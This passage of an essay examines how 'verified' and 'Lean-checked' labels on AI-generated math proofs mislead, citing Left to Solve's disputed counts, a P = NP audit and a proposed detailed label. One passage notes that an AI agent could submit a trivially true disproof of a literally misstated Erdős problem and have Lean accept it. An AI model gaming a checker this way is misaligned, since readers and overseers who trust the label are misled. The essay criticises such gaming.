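That log still doesn't show who ran each review. The research agent can run experiments, commission reviews and fix the problems they find, so one person may control the whole process. A sponsor can be hard to identify even when a project is open about its work, as with Open Goat. On November 25 Maier wrote that Brilliant, a design-tool company, ran the project. The site now names Lior and Ami as the founders and still invites visitors to try Brilliant. According to the site, sponsoring "buys recognition on the site, not results." This claim is easy to believe for Lean's checks, which money can't influence, but harder to confirm for the agents' judgments about wording.

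### Labels that cover several checks or go out of date

On bigcompute-science, "verified" can mean that an AI reviewer compared a claim with the literature, or that the site reran a computation and got the same numbers. A literature check might miss a wrong digit that a rerun would catch. Neither method checks a proof, as the site's page makes clear.

ProofAtlas uses separate labels, and quoting only one can mislead. For example, it describes a counterexample to a conjecture about the game Domineering as both a "Lean-checked counterexample" and an "unverified manuscript". Both descriptions can be right because Lean checked the counterexample but not the manuscript around it. Quoting only the first would make the evidence seem stronger than it is, and quoting only the second would make it seem weaker.

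The word "resolved" can also cover different outcomes. bigcompute-science reports that 93% of 249 issues are resolved. One of these has the note "We cannot fix this without rerunning computations". It may have been fixed later, or the claim may have been weakened instead, which would be a legitimate solution, but the percentage doesn't separate fixes from weakened claims.

Labels also go out of date. All 12 issues with the finding that contained the circular proof are now marked as resolved, but its verdict is still "revise & resubmit", which may make the work look worse than it is. The more common danger is that an old approval stays on a paper after someone finds an error. ProofAtlas reduces this risk by tying each status to a version, so an approval of version 1 doesn't carry over to version 2. It also discloses that only 148 of the 500 entries in its list of open problems have a separately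 dated status note, and it doesn't promise that anyone has checked the literature since.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even an up-to-date label from Lean can mislead if the formal statement is wrong. Erdős problem 123 asks whether, for any pairwise coprime integers a, b and c that are at least 1, every large integer is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another. Taken literally, the answer is no, because if a, b and c are all 1, the only number of that form is 1 and the only possible sum is 1. An agent could submit this worthless disproof, and Lean would accept it. Snyder's project proves the statement for integers greater than 1 and names this version "IntendedStatement" in the code, so readers can see the change.

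A recent claim to have proved P = NP is a more serious case. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the author's Lean code on December 5. All 25 modules passed, with no missing proofs or extra axioms, but their theorems do not imply P = NP. The method solves puzzles by combining clues, up to four pieces at a time. The formal theorem guarantees an answer only if that limit can grow with the puzzle, which could make the method very slow. With the limit fixed at four, the author's program returned "UNDECIDED" on some puzzles with only 16 variables.

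The audit page puts "Claimed" next to "Lean built & kernel-checked". The second label is accurate about the code, but anyone who copied it alone would give a false impression of the result.

### The dispute over Left to Solve's count

In the last week of November, news reports cited a rapidly growing number of problems solved through Left to Solve. On November 29, Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили платформу Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. задач* (2026) reported that the site had found and verified solutions to almost 2,000. Two days later, *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, in Tom's Guide, described the effort as solving open problems.

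The computer scientist Richard DeMillo objected on December 2. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on DeMillo's blog, puts the reported count at 2,616. It argues that thousands of the accepted proofs still need adjudication and that many have already been classified as answering the wrong question, but it doesn't break these numbers down. DeMillo is a longtime critic of formal verification, and the same blog called the Riemann hypothesis proof invalid two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The objection therefore needs checking against the site's own figures.

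On November 26, Left to Solve reported 368 Lean proofs, "mostly of known results", and zero solved open problems. The site listed 1,939 open problems with a Lean statement and 1,986 known results that had no Lean proof yet. A Lean proof of a known result is useful but doesn't solve an open problem, so the number of proofs is not the number of open problems solved.

The later count of 2,616 is 677 more than the 1,939 open problems on that list, so at least 677 of the results must have been known results, smaller steps of other problems, or statements that someone added during the week. New statements are a particular concern because people had little time to check them.

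The number of open problems in the site's headline also fell by 12,178, from 57,410 on November 26 to 45,232 in DeMillo's post. Even 2,616 solutions would explain only about a fifth of that. Most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the removal of duplicates or of problems that were not really open.

The problems also vary widely in difficulty, which the site estimates on a scale from 1 to 100, with P versus NP at 100. Its "quickest wins" include a problem rated 6 that, judging by its title, asks only about the first term of a sequence. Results were much less dramatic in a test on harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem for 68 open Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none.

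DeMillo is therefore right that the headlines overstated the result. The number of Lean proofs was probably accurate, but it isn't the number of open problems solved, and it is still unclear how many of the 2,616 were open problems with a correct formal statement. The site had made that distinction on its front page before the headlines appeared. It also publishes its failures, which few announcements of AI results do. On November 26, agents had attempted 1,109 problems since midnight and submitted 520 proofs, of which Lean had accepted 357.

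Some of the site's promotional wording makes the confusion worse, however. The site promises solvers permanent credit because Lean checked the proof, "so no one can take it away." If adjudicators later find that the formal statement was wrong, the site will have to withdraw that credit.

Open Goat's counters have a similar problem. About 20 hours after launch, they showed 457 checked lemmas, but Maier found that none of the project's research programs had reached a checked milestone. The home page showed 224 lemmas for P ≠ NP and none for P = NP, with a note that this split was not a probability. An earlier version of *Does P = NP?* also warned that "No result here is a proof unless it says checked." These notes are accurate, but a bar that fills on one side still looks like progress toward an answer.

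### A model label

A good label would list each check separately and put the most important limitation first. In the example below, the paper, people, models and developers are all invented. The example uses the same columns as the record of checks described earlier, with the verdicts added.

> Lean has checked Theorem 1. One of three AI reviewers found a gap in Lemma 4 of the printed proof, and the author has not yet answered.

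| What was checked | Method and version | Who chose and paid | What the reviewer saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of Theorem 1 | Lean 4.32.2, nanoda and comparator | Author; the site reran it | The code | Accepted |
| Formal statement against the paper | Ana Ruiz, number theorist, without AI | Site | Both statements, no reviews | They match, except that the formal version requires n ≥ 2 |
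| Printed proof | Model A 2.1, Developer X | Author | The paper and the author's prompt | Accepted |
| Printed proof | Model B 5.0, Developer Y | Author | The paper and the author's prompt | Accepted |
| Printed proof | Model C 3.4, Developer Z | Site | The paper and the site's prompt | Refused: gap in Lemma 4 |

- Help with writing: Model A 2.1 drafted the proof of Lemma 4.
- Other runs: the author reports two private runs of Model A on version 1. Both refused.
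- Shared errors: nobody has tested these three reviewers together on seeded errors.
- Links: the paper, Lean code, prompts, all five reports, and the open objection to Lemma 4.
- Date: December 1, 2026, for version 3 only. Any new version starts as "not yet checked".

A site could truthfully summarize the same facts as "Verified by Lean and two AI models", but that would hide the refusal and Model A's approval of a lemma it had drafted. It would also suggest that Lean had checked the printed proof. With the longer label, a reader who only needs Theorem 1 for n ≥ 2 can see that it is safe to rely on with confidence, while one who wants to reuse Lemma 4 can see that they should wait.

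Someone besides the author should help decide what the formal statement is. Rute has urged the Lean community to think seriously about how to specify target theorems, so that people can tell whether a proof proves them. For famous problems, a label could then link to a statement that experts agreed on before anyone submitted a proof.

Most of the label takes almost no extra work to produce because the site already has the information when it runs the checks. The exception is Ruiz's comparison of the formal statement with the paper, which takes expert time. A site that can't arrange this comparison should write "nobody has compared the formal statement with the paper", because readers can easily overlook an empty field and are even more likely to overlook a missing line.

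### False disclosures and privacy

Authors can lie on such a label, most easily about things that leave no public trace, such as which model gave a verdict or how many private runs came before it. A site can prevent some of these lies by running the reviews itself, since it then knows the model, the prompt and the number of runs. Otherwise it can rerun a random sample. If it reruns 5% of reviews and an author falsifies 20, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Reruns won't catch every lie, because an honest rerun can also give a different verdict, but the site can ask an author for an explanation if their reported approvals often turn into refusals.

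The line about private runs is worth including even though it will always depend on trust. An author who had ten refusals and writes "none" has made a false statement that a journal or employer can act on, whereas leaving them out without being asked would only have been selective.

Crediting account names, as Left to Solve does with GitHub names, doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person controls several accounts. A site that counts accounts as separate reviewers therefore has to confirm who controls them.

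Naming reviewers conflicts with privacy. A junior mathematician may not want to reject a senior colleague's proof in public, and journals keep referees anonymous partly for this reason. The site could confirm the reviewer's identity privately and publish only the relevant ties, for example "a number theorist with no connection to the author, known to the site". Readers would have to trust the site, which is reasonable if it has no stake in the result. The site should still name the person who compares the formal statement with the paper.

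Prompts and reviews can also contain confidential material, such as an unpublished idea. The site can keep them private for a fixed period but immediately publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. When the text comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't been changed. The label should give the date the text will become public, since a promise to publish "later" is easy to forget.

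### Readers who see only the badge

Most readers will never open the table, and journalists and AI agents may copy only the badge. ProofAtlas offers its checked results for other agents to build on, so an agent that takes "checked" to mean that the paper is right could spread an error through many later proofs before a person notices.

The badge therefore has to be accurate when read alone. "Lean-checked theorem, printed proof disputed" is short and would be hard to misuse, whereas a green tick can't show that the printed proof is disputed. Where there isn't space for a sentence, the badge should show the weakest result that matters, much as bigcompute-science shows the lowest badge any reviewer gave. An author with one serious unanswered objection would then have a reason to answer it, because another approval wouldn't change the badge.

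Sites should also serve the badge from a live link rather than as an image that people can copy. If the site withdraws the label, every page that uses the link shows the withdrawal. Screenshots and news stories will still show the old version, so the badge should include its date and the paper's version number.
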